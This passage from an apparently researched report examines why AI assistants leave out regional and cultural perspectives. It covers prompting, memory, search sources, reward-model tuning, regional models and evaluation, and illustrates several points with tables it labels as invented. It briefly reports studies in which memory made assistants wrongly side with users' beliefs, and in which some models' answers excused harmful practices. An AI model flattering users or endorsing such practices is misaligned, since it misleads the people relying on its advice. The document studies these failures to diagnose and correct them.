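where m04 is the average answer to question 4, and so on. If one average is off by a single point on the five-point answer scale, the score is off by 35. The French-prompted models missed by about 31 points per dimension, so one badly answered question in each dimension could account for the whole miss. Luther and Brown themselves note that a question or two drove most of the differences on each dimension.

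The wording of the prompt matters about as much as the choice of model. Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking for a prediction of local opinion worked best for three of the four models they tested, and that saying where the user was from did little. A Jordanian who writes "I'm from Jordan" may therefore get an answer further from Jordanian opinion than if they had asked what most Jordanians would say. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and small on trust in institutions and democracy. Religion and gender roles are among the best-known differences between countries, so the models may have been relying more on countries' reputations than on detailed knowledge.

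Cultural prompting may also work less well outside English. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), it cut the total distance from China and the United States by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Simplified Chinese. This may be because there was less to correct. At least one model, GPT-4.1, was already close to China when the questions were in Chinese.

### Asking for a short answer

A user who asks for two sentences about ageing parents probably wants to save time, not to exclude the eldest son. But a short answer forces the model to choose what to leave out. As with the metaphors for time, a set of replies that each give one idea is far less varied than a set of replies that each give several.

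Kirsten and colleagues tested the reverse, asking for more names. They compared ten answers from each method. Asking for several names at once, or repeatedly asking for alternatives, recovered a median of 51 to 85 more valid names in total across prompts than asking the ordinary question ten times. A user who wants only "a well-known chemist" does not see the additional names.

There is also evidence that small restrictions on style can remove much of an answer's content. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, told models to avoid commas, bullet points or the word "the". In a sample of answers from three small models, the restricted answers kept only 49.8% of the original factual claims. When bullet points were banned, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. Models that wrote freely first and then rewrote the answer under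 the restriction kept 59% to 96% of the length, so they were able to write fuller answers while following it. A company that bans bullet points to make its assistant sound friendlier could lose a list of regional views without noticing.

Answers can sometimes be shortened without harm. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) classed about 18% of the content of 500 answers as irrelevant, 21% as additional information and 11.5% as explanation. It concludes that models can drop the last two without loss of quality when a concise answer is enough. However, a note that the rule differs in other countries would probably count as additional information, so a model trained to cut such material might remove what a user abroad needs.

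All of this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compared the regional perspectives in short and long answers to the same question. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, though the comparison would be easy to run.

### Custom instructions, memory and profiles

Many assistants store information about the user, in custom instructions that the user writes or in a memory that the system builds from conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, compared custom instructions and memory in ChatGPT. They gave it either typically Republican or typically Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT gave more answers about "economy" and "local" matters when it had the Republican views, and more about "democracy" and "global" matters when it had the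 Democratic ones. Custom instructions and memory had similar effects.

This small study tested one older model on American politics, and it doesn't show what effect a stored home country would have. ChatGPT didn't save a statement to memory even when it was repeated ten times, and it saved a view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion. Anyone testing memory should therefore check the settings page to see what the system has saved.

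#### The view the user is presumed to hold

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with a user's profile, such as being 45, having a degree and living in Asia. They had seven models answer 55 questions for each of 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey. The models were given no information about the person, a short profile, or an invented conversation in that person's style. The researchers then measured how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the typical answers of that person's group than the person's own answers were. For real people resampled from the same group, the rate was about 50%.

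With a profile, GPT-5.1's rate was 81% and the larger Qwen2.5 model's was 83%. The gain in accuracy was small, with the correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the person's real ones rising from 0.58 to 0.61.

The high rate does not by itself show a fault, because a statistician who knew only someone's age, education and continent would also guess the group's typical answers, and would score close to 100%. The guess becomes a problem when an assistant treats it as the user's own opinion. If a Pakistani daughter shares the work with her brothers, and the assistant sees "Pakistan" in her profile and describes only the eldest son's duty, the answer leaves out her own family's arrangement.

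Conversations lowered GPT-5.1's rate to 32%, which Zhong and colleagues see as a partial remedy for stereotyping. But the correlation with people's real answers also fell, to 0.54 for conversations about careers and 0.57 for those about investments. Both correlations are lower than the one with no information at all, so the model may just have been guessing less accurately.

Memory can also make an assistant more agreeable. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), assistants wrongly sided with the user's beliefs 19.3% of the time without memory and about 37.5% to 44.9% of the time with it. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems fetch many entries even when a question is unrelated to earlier topics, and that models then overuse them. A remark about a holiday in Texas could therefore affect a later answer about pensions. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026),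 Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues reduced such leaks by an average of 8.8% with their best method of sorting memories by area of life.

#### More variety between users

Personalisation can also increase variety. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste the same questions into their own accounts. When the researchers asked for five companies through a connection with no user history, Tesla appeared in 93% of replies, compared with 35% of the replies users received.

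Tests without user history can therefore make a system look more uniform than it is. But the comparison changed more than the user's history, so some of the difference may come from other features of the apps, such as hidden instructions. More variety between users also doesn't mean that any one user sees more variety. If half of all users read only about the eldest son and half only about care homes, the answers are balanced overall, but each user misses one of the two.

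### Which sources a search brings in

The language of the question had little effect on the models' opinions, but it matters a great deal for web search. Zha and Chang (*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. They sent the same health questions from different countries and measured the share of cited sources with a local web address, such as one ending in .jp for Japan.

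| Asked from | In English | In the country's main language |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

Location made some difference to searches in English. The local share was 48.2% for Australia and 41.3% for Britain, but only 2.3% for India and 0.2% for Nigeria, where many people search in English. The real figures for India and Nigeria are probably higher, because a local site, such as a Lagos hospital's, may well have an address ending in .com, which wasn't counted as local.

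A page in the user's language can still come from another country. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI citations on mental health, found that questions in Spanish most often led to Spanish-language pages on US government sites. Sites based in Spanish-speaking countries supplied only a small part of the Spanish material. Some languages also got few sources of any kind. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English but 4.3 in Twi, a Ghanaian language, and cited none in a third of its Twi answers. Perplexity varied much less, averaging between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in all seven languages.

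#### News from Latin America

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of location and language together. It put questions about 1,901 news events from spring 2025 in nine countries to three search engines and four AI models with web search. Each question was asked in English and in the local language, with the user's location set to the United States or to the country concerned.

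When people searched from their home country in their own language, only 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic. The AI models' share was lower, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and up to 11.6 for Perplexity. For other combinations of language and location, the results varied by model. Perplexity didn't seem to adjust to the user's location at all.

Kerche and colleagues also measured how much the models relied on the same outlets for different events. For English questions about a single country, every model used a narrower range of outlets than the search engines did. Results for questions in local languages were mixed, with Grok 3 using a wider range than the search engines. All four models were small or old by the time the study appeared, so current products may do better. A domestic outlet isn't always the better source, particularly where the government controls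 the press.

#### Whether models prefer English sources

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but the chatbots answered with the 10% to 12% figure from English sources.

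English Wikipedia was the largest source of Hindi citations, but it made up only 3.1% of them. Accuracy in Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish was within about two points of English, which suggests that the problem has more to do with Hindi search than with non-English languages in general. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that AI search engines mostly cited Japanese and French sites for questions in those languages. English sites had a larger share for German and Spanish questions, nearly half in Gemini's case, and Claude relied heavily on English sites throughout.

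These audits can support the claim that a system cites mostly English sources, but they don't show that the model prefers an English page to an equally good local one. The search tool may never have found the local page, or its publisher may have blocked AI companies. To test for a preference, researchers would have to give a model two equally relevant pages, one in each language, with different facts, then repeat the test with the order swapped.

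#### When search widens an answer

Search helps with recent facts. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbots' accuracy fell by between 31 and 46 percentage points when search was switched off. Search can also make answers more varied, though earlier results showed larger gains for some countries than others. It seems to help less with customs and values. Kerche and colleagues describe an experiment in which Google search slightly improved Gemini's accuracy on cultural questions but also made it more likely to choose stereotyped answers. Search is most likely to add a regional perspective when local people have written about the subject online and the query is in their language. A system that translates every question into English before searching loses much of that benefit.

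### One question in four forms

The earlier Bengali example compared questions in two languages, each with and without a place. These four forms also work for open questions if the tester records more than whether the local answer appears. Jeripity Venkata used them for advice, but asked in English without naming a country only for the United States. Running all four forms for every country is better. In the invented counts below, a tester asks 50 times in each form who should look after an ageing parent, using fresh conversations with web search on and with memory and location off.

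| Form | Mentions the eldest son | Gives him as the only view | Names the country it assumes | Cites a Pakistani source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no place | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| English, "I live in Lahore" | 31 | 18 | 47 | 9 |
| Urdu, no place | 12 | 3 | 4 | 21 |
| Urdu, "I live in Lahore" | 33 | 20 | 48 | 30 |

Naming the place in the question adds 29 mentions in English and 21 in Urdu. Switching from English to Urdu adds ten mentions when the question names no place but only two when it does, and a difference of two could easily be chance. The language therefore seems to work mainly as a weak clue to the place.

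The other columns show problems that the first one doesn't. In the second row, 18 of the 31 replies give the eldest son as the only view, so the system has replaced one omission with several. In the third row, 21 replies cite a Pakistani source but only 12 mention the eldest son. The tester should open the cited pages to check whether they discuss him and the model left him out.

It also helps to repeat the test for a place where people would answer differently, such as Leeds. If "I live in Leeds" brings in the eldest son just as often, the model is responding to the mention of a place rather than to Lahore in particular. The tester can then keep one version of the question and change one other factor, such as a two-sentence limit, a stored profile, the product's location setting or web search.

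### Asking where the user is, or listing several places

When the answer to a question depends on the place, a system can guess, list several answers or ask the user, but models rarely ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on questions with missing details, such as a date, a version or a country. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when they had to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less. The models also wrongly called many clear questions ambiguous, so prompting them to ask whenever they see ambiguity would produce many needless questions.

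*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for deciding when to ask the user a clarifying question. The system lists the possible meanings of the user's question, gives each a probability, and estimates how useful an immediate answer would be across all of them. It can then compare answering immediately with asking first.

Suppose someone asks in English when the tax year ends, and the system estimates a 50% chance that the user is in the United States, 20% for Britain, 10% for India and 20% for countries with other dates. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, giving only the American date has an expected score of 0.5, while listing the dates for all three countries has an expected score of 0.8. Asking which country the user is in scores 1 minus a penalty for the interruption, so it beats the list only if that penalty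 is below 0.2. If the list labels each date with its country, a user in Kenya can also see that Kenya is missing, which they couldn't tell from "31 December" alone.

In an emergency, waiting for a reply could be dangerous, so the system should immediately list the main emergency numbers with their countries. If someone needs help with a tax return, asking which country it is for is worth the delay. For the question about the ageing parent, knowing the country isn't enough, because Pakistanis disagree with each other too. The system would do better to describe several views first, then offer to say more about a particular place. Models tend to add the American answer to lists whether or not it is relevant, so the developer should check which countries the lists include.

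Asking users questions can also make them less likely to catch errors. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, with an assistant that either answered directly or first asked two questions about their preferences. When the assistant asked first, people were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to accept an error in the part of the decision that a question had addressed. A user who has just told an assistant that she lives in Bolivia may therefore be more likely to trust a wrong Bolivian tax rule.

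Asking users where they are also intrudes on their privacy. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants, mostly young students, weighed the convenience of chatbot memory against the risk to their privacy. Someone asking about abortion or about criticising a government may have good reason not to name their country, and a list of answers by country lets them find the one they need without naming it.

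Using the phone or browser's location saves the user a question, but it can give the wrong country. A Pakistani student in Toronto who asks about her parents in Lahore doesn't need Canadian advice. "Which country is this about?" is a better question than "Where are you?" because it identifies the relevant country without requiring her to reveal her own location. The system can use her reply in that conversation and save it only if she agrees.

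## Choosing a correction and checking that it works

The right correction depends on which stage lost the perspective and on how much of the system the person making the correction controls. In the table below, a deploying organisation is one that builds a product on another company's model.

| Diagnosed cause | Correction | Cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training text has little on the perspective | Add regional text or give it more weight, then train further | High: text, staff and thousands of GPU-hours | Developer, or anyone able to train an open model |
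| Filters removed the regional text | Change the filters or their cut-off scores | Low to change, high to retrain | Developer |
| Instruction examples give only one kind of answer | Add examples written by people in the region | Moderate: mostly writers' time | Developer, or anyone able to train an open model |
| Raters never saw the perspective | Negatively-correlated sampling | Low for the prompt, moderate for new ratings | Developer |
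| Tuning amplified the majority's choice | Soft Preference Learning, or a reward model for each country | Moderate: ratings and a new tuning run | Developer |
| The model has the knowledge but doesn't use it | Cultural prompting, asking which place the question concerns, or steering vectors | Very low for prompts, moderate for steering | User or deploying organisation; steering needs access to the model's internals |
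| Short answers or decoding settings drop the perspective | Ask for several views, or relax the limits | Low: longer answers | User, deploying organisation or developer |
| Search brings in foreign sources | Search in the local language, or add a collection of local documents | Low to moderate, with upkeep | Deploying organisation |
| A stored profile narrows the answers | Edit it or switch it off | Some convenience | User |

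Quick corrections are worth trying first, even when the diagnosis is uncertain. A company can test a new prompt in an afternoon, and if the model then answers accurately about the eldest son, it doesn't need retraining. Training becomes worthwhile when the model can't describe him with any prompt, or when the developer wants to change the default for everyone.

### Adding or reweighting regional text

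A developer can add text from a region or train the model more often on the text already in the corpus. Suppose 1% of a corpus comes from Honduras. Training on each Honduran page five times as often raises Honduras's share to 5 ÷ (99 + 5), or 4.8%. This reweighting requires no new text, but it can't supply views that those pages lack, and the model may memorise their wording.

Training a new model from scratch is very expensive, so most teams continue pretraining a finished model on a new mixture of data. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how a national research programme did this for Southeast Asia. The team started from two of Nvidia's open Nemotron models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. It trained them on instructions in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese, and on code and reasoning problems to preserve their general skills. Each set of instructions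 had four times the weight of each set of problems. In later training, a much larger Nemotron model supervised the two models' answers.

The larger model took roughly 8,700 GPU-hours, based on the published hours and numbers of chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $26,000, not counting salaries, data or failed attempts. A whole regional project costs far more. According to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026), Microsoft is giving the Latin American model LatamGPT $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, and about 60 institutions from 15 countries have taken part.

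Adding text helps some languages more than others. The SEA-LION team kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many pieces as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. This probably makes those languages harder for the model to learn, so a developer should check how the tokenizer splits a language before paying for more text.

It also matters who wrote the text. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) found that the developers of several Hindi models had relied on machine translations of English instructions. A Hindi translation of American advice about care homes gives a model practice in Hindi but no information about Indian families.

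### Reward models for a single country

A developer can also change whose preferences the model learns. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, adapt a general reward model separately for each country, so that a Chilean version could score answers for Chilean users. The method, SCPO for short, has four steps:

1. The general reward model scores both answers in every pair that people from the country rated.
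2. A filter drops the pairs on which the general model already agrees with the raters, since these contain little that is specific to the country.
3. Each remaining pair gets a weight:

   weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer) / β)

   where the scores come from the general model, and a smaller β makes the weights differ more.
4. The country's reward model trains on these pairs in the usual way, except that each pair counts in proportion to its weight.

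Here are three invented choices by Mexican raters, with β set to 1.

| Preferred over rejected | General model's score difference | Kept? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear answer over a muddled one | +1.0 | No | – |
| A formal tone over a casual one | −0.2 | Yes | 0.82 |
| The eldest son over an open conversation | −3.0 | Yes | 0.05 |

The weights favour mild disagreements with the general model. Oh and colleagues argue that strong ones are more likely to be a rater's mistake or an extreme view. That may often be true, but if the general model is biased against the eldest son, the method nearly ignores the ratings that could correct that bias.

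#### How much SCPO gained

The researchers used PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and measured how often each reward model picked the answer that the country's raters had preferred. For a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, average accuracy was 58.6% at the start, 62.1% after ordinary training on all of the country's ratings, and 63.4% with the tuned version of SCPO. The reported gain of up to 7 points comes from Mexico, where accuracy rose from 60.9% with ordinary training to 67.7% with an untuned version of SCPO. For Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, the best version of SCPO beat ordinary training by only 0.15 points.

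These comparisons may rest on very few people. The study included countries with just over 20 respondents and set aside 15% of each country's respondents for testing, so a country's test group could be as small as three.

Choosing pairs by disagreement seems to help. With about 58% of the ratings, SCPO reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same size. The weights are essential, though, because filtering without them lowered accuracy to 47%, worse than guessing.

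The researchers also looked separately at the pairs on which the country's raters had disagreed with the general model. The tuned version matched the raters' choices on 29% of these pairs, compared with 27% for ordinary training. The researchers don't want this figure to be very high, because that could mean the model had learned extreme views. But a regional omission often involves exactly this kind of disagreement, so the method may do little to correct it.

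The results look better in a second test, on GlobalOpinionQA, where average similarity to survey answers in four countries rose from 83.0 to 89.7. However, the researchers left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there, and they compared SCPO with the unadjusted model instead of with ordinary training.

All the ratings, including those from Chile and Mexico, were of conversations in English. The study also tested only the reward models, not an assistant trained with them. As the earlier example of Starling showed, a reward model's biases about countries may not carry over to the assistant. SCPO is worth trying when ratings are scarce, but a developer should judge it by the finished assistant's answers.

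### Models built in and for a region

Some governments and companies want their own models. Noor and Kanitroj (2025), in *Western Bias in AI*, note that Southeast Asia has more than 1,200 languages and that developers there must choose between training new models and adapting existing ones. Most adapt existing ones, and according to *OpenSeal* (2026), the region's best-known models all began as open multilingual models from elsewhere.

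#### Southeast Asia

SEA-LION has some of the best results. On tests of cultural knowledge and reasoning, the 120-billion-parameter model beat the Nemotron model it was based on in all seven languages tested, raising the average score from about 35 to 56. Part of the Filipino test was to write a suitable reply to an everyday situation, which is closer to real use than multiple choice. The smaller SEA-LION model averaged 39, compared with 34 for one general Nemotron model of its size and 40 for a newer one. It did worse than both in Thai.

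*SEA-LION-v4.8* compares these models only with other Nemotron models, so it doesn't show whether they beat the best general ones. Some of the improvement may also come from the much larger model that supervised the training. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) provides other evidence that adaptation helps. It tested 17 models on the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries. All did poorly, but models adapted to the region did better, and so did models with culture-aware prompts.

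#### Latin America

LatamGPT is Meta's Llama 3.1 with further training on regional text. Its developers released it in June 2026 without test scores, so the researcher Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests, which he describes in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (2026). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, all in Spanish.

| Test | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
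| CHOCLO: 104,847 questions on regional culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: 500 questions on regional culture | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: general reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |

The lead on CHOCLO is small, but with so many questions it is too large to be chance. However, the same project produced the test and the model, so the training text may suit the test unusually well. On Trueque, the lead over Llama could easily be chance, and a smaller general model did much better.

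LatamGPT's general reasoning score is nearly 16 points below Llama's. Araujo suspects that the further training erased some of what the model had learned. Meta's instruction tuning may also have been better, and he couldn't separate the two explanations because the intermediate version isn't public. *Local Knowledge at a Price* argues that the regional text may be worth more than the model, since other developers could train on it or let their models search it. That seems right, given how quickly newer models overtake a regional one.

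*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. In Spanish, the Chilean model PatagonIA answered 82.0% correctly and came third of nine models. Two general models, Mistral-large (85.4%) and Mistral-medium (83.9%), scored higher, and GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly lower (81.5%).

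#### India and the Arab world

The results from India are the most discouraging. Agarwal and colleagues compared six models made for Indian users with six general ones. They asked the models, in English, 94 survey questions that Indians and Americans answer differently. None of the Indian models leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and three leaned significantly towards American opinion.

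For four of the Indian models, the researchers could also test the general model each was built from. On 46 questions about Indian customs, three of the four were less accurate than their general models, and the other was about 3 points more accurate. Sarvam-M, the most accurate, scored 79%, compared with 81% for its general model. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether a guest may pass the salt with her left hand, it scored 35%, compared with 61%. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were so few questions, but they provide no evidence that regional training helped.

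Agarwal and colleagues then had 115 Indians write short essays, most of them with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. When the topic was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions weren't Indian. For an essay on India's Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue. Telling it that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions were still clichés, such as "spices that tell a story".

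The evidence on Arabic models is similar. Fanar did no better than general models on *WorldView-Bench*. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in Arabic in which even models built for Arabic favoured Western people and settings. It also cites a comparison of Chinese and American models that did find traces of each country's values, so a model's origin can matter somewhat.

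A regional model is therefore a reasonable choice for better Burmese or Tamil, and perhaps for local facts. There is little evidence that it will represent local opinions better, and it may still leave the eldest son out of its answers.

### What the default should be

One survey question in the Indian study was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. About 53% of Indians said it would be somewhat or very good, while Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a failure to reflect Indian opinion, but many people would welcome the model's answer. Who is right depends on what a default answer should do.

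Some people think a model's answers should reflect the user's society. Every default reflects some society's assumptions, so a model that doesn't adapt gives a woman in Lahore the assumptions of California. She has to live with whatever she decides among relatives and neighbours, and advice that ignores their expectations could do her serious harm. Plum and colleagues argue that a model should adjust to the values and norms of individual users, and that some "bias" is desirable if it lets a model represent a particular culture's point of view.

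Others want the default to present the range of reasonable views. The woman in Lahore may disagree with her neighbours, and she learns nothing new from an answer that repeats their view. If she reads about care by the eldest son, shared care and public services, she can choose for herself, and the system doesn't have to infer where she lives or what she believes. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answers get longer.

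A third group wants standards such as human rights to apply everywhere. A custom may do the most harm to people with little say in it, such as wives, servants or religious minorities, and they need the same protection in every country. These standards aren't purely Western. African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and Africa, the Arab world and Southeast Asia have adopted charters of their own.

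#### "Should LLMs be WEIRD?"

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether moving away from Western values also brings discriminatory beliefs. They gave World Values Survey questions to five models that are now old and measured how closely the answers matched those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated an article of a human rights charter. The judges were correct in about 91% of cases in a sample that people had checked.

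| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

The table shows the share of answers judged to violate human rights. Zhou and colleagues report that BLOOM and Qwen, the least WEIRD models, were 2% to 4% more likely to produce such answers. One of BLOOM's answers, for example, was in agreement with the statement that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man".

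That figure compares them only with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD model overall, yet its rate under the Universal Declaration was almost the same as Qwen's, and its rate under each of the three regional charters was higher than BLOOM's. Llama 3, which was also fairly WEIRD, agreed with the statement about fatherhood too. GPT-4 may have done well because OpenAI trained it more carefully, and five models are too few to separate the effect of that training from the effect of its values.

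Some of the "violations" are also questionable. The judges flagged answers saying that opposition candidates are fairly often prevented from running for office, even though such answers report an abuse without approving of it.

The survey itself supports the worry better. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan said never. A model that accurately reflected opinion in Tajikistan would sometimes excuse domestic violence. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on written human rights principles, but expect this to solve only part of the problem.

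#### Using different defaults for different questions

Human rights work well as a minimum standard but leave most everyday questions open. They rule out advising a man to control his wife but don't settle whether the eldest son or all the children should care for a parent. Human rights charters can also differ in emphasis. Article 29 of the African charter includes a duty to support one's parents when they are in need.

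It therefore seems best for a model to give facts such as tax dates for the place the question is about, describe several views where reasonable people disagree, and keep a minimum standard for advice that could hurt someone. The model can still report that many people in a country accept a harmful practice, as long as it doesn't recommend the practice. This won't satisfy everyone, because people also disagree about what counts as harm.

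### The people a country average leaves out

A default that reflects a society usually reflects its majority. In the Pew survey on support in old age, 23% of Pakistanis didn't name the family. A default based on the majority's answer would leave them out, and they may include many people without a family to rely on. An American default also leaves out minorities in the United States, so replacing one country's average with another's only changes which people are left out.

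Averages also depend on whom researchers ask. The Chileans who rated English conversations for PRISM may not be typical of Chile, and a model trained on their preferences could still leave out the views of Mapuche speakers or people in poor rural areas. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating countries as single groups can hide minorities within them.

Defenders of national data can reply that it's often the only representative data available, and that a few hand-picked community members may be even less typical. Agarwal and colleagues suggest combining large surveys, which show how common a view is, with close work in communities, which can uncover views the surveys didn't cover. When survey data are broken down by region, religion, sex or age, a tester should check whether a correction helps each group or only the largest one. A model's answer can also mention that people in a country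 disagree, which is safer than presenting the national average as everyone's opinion.

### Acceptance checks

A correction can raise the score on the questions used to design it but fail on others. The tester should set aside some questions before work begins, preferably written by different people and on subjects that the correction didn't target. If the correction uses ratings, no rater should appear in both the training and test data, which is how Oh and colleagues split theirs. The AI Singapore team ran each test eight times and averaged the scores, which makes it less likely that a lucky run will be mistaken for a real improvement.

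Evaluators should compare the corrected system with the same system before the correction, not with a different model. They should test general accuracy as well as local knowledge, or they could miss a loss like LatamGPT's.

The tester should count stereotyping separately, because more mentions of a culture aren't always better. *Advancing Equitable AI* (2025) gave 54 questions about Latin America to six models and to Latin American users. ChatGPT averaged 0.29 regional keywords per response, compared with 0.06 and 0.02 for two groups of users. People rarely mention their own culture in every sentence, so an answer full of local references may have been written for outsiders. The tester should record how often answers present one view as the only local one and how often they add irrelevant customs.

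People from the region should then read the answers without knowing which version produced them. The reviewers should differ in age, sex, religion and class, and be free to say that the list of expected views is wrong. If they disagree, the tester should report the split, because a majority vote could hide the same minorities again.

Finally, the tester should check whether the correction has created a new default. A correction meant to add Latin American perspectives might make every answer reflect only Mexico or Spain. All the models that Karmim and colleagues tested, including PatagonIA, did better on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America, although the two sets may not be equally hard. The tester can check by asking the same questions about smaller countries in the region and about places that the correction shouldn't affect.

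#### A before-and-after decision with invented numbers

Suppose a money-transfer company has customers in Lahore and Leeds, and its assistant rarely mentions Pakistani views on family matters. The model can describe those views accurately when asked follow-up questions, so the company compares two new prompts. Prompt A tells the model to answer for someone in Pakistan. Prompt B tells it to describe the main views, and who holds them, when people disagree.

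The company writes 40 new open questions for each city and collects five replies to each question, for a total of 200 replies per city. It also asks 100 factual questions about Pakistan and 100 general ones. Before looking at any results, it decides that a new prompt must meet the limits in the last column. All the numbers are invented.

| Check | Before | Prompt A | Prompt B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
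| Lahore replies that include a relevant Pakistani view | 23% | 82% | 69% | At least 60% |
| Lahore replies that give one view as the only Pakistani one | 5% | 48% | 9% | At most 10% |
| Lahore replies that most Pakistani reviewers call fair | 26% | 41% | 66% | At least 60% |
| Leeds replies that add irrelevant Pakistani customs | 2% | 59% | 6% | At most 10% |
| General facts correct | 93% | 92% | 92% | At least 91% |
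| Pakistani facts correct | 71% | 84% | 73% | No worse than before |

Prompt A does best on the first row, so a company that measured only mentions would choose it. But nearly half of its Lahore replies present one view as the whole country's. Using the prompt only for customers in Pakistan would solve the problem in Leeds, but the Lahore replies would still make this mistake.

Prompt B passes every check, but its figure of 69% is less certain than it looks. It comes from 200 replies, five to each question, and replies to the same question tend to be alike, so the effective sample is closer to 40. Prompt B also does little to improve the score for facts, since the rise from 71% to 73% could be chance. Prompt A's score of 84% shows that the model can give more Pakistani facts when it is told which country to answer for.

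The company therefore keeps Prompt B for open questions and has the assistant ask which country a factual question concerns. Because the company used these test questions to choose a prompt, it writes new questions to test the combined version before releasing it.

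## Why users are not told what is missing, and how to tell them

Even after it was corrected, the money-transfer company's assistant included no relevant Pakistani views in 31% of the Lahore test replies. A customer who gets one of those replies cannot tell that anything is missing. The company could tell her, but most companies say very little about such gaps, for several reasons.

An omission is undisclosed when the user gets no sign that a relevant perspective is missing, which can happen even if nobody at the company has noticed the gap. Deception, by contrast, requires someone to create a false impression on purpose. If the company knew about the 31% and still advertised "advice that fits every culture", it would be deceiving its customers. If it had never tested the assistant in Lahore, it would be careless at worst, though its customers would be just as badly informed. Accusing a company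 of deception therefore takes evidence of what its staff knew, such as internal test results. A tester can show an undisclosed omission with only the answer and a list of the views people in the region hold.

### Reasons for the silence

A company can't report omissions it has never looked for. Finding them requires questions and reviewers from every country the company serves, and developers have tended to start with their own country. Kazemi and colleagues quote the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI admitted that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and "with a US-centric point of view".

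Tests of related problems, such as political bias, don't show whether an assistant leaves out regional perspectives. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an effort to measure whether ChatGPT is politically objective. An assistant could pass such a test by treating American Democrats and Republicans even-handedly and still never mention the eldest son.

Developers also treat their training data as a trade secret. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires summaries of training data. In its complaint, xAI called such datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI later argued that even a partial account of its sources could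 show rivals what data to collect.

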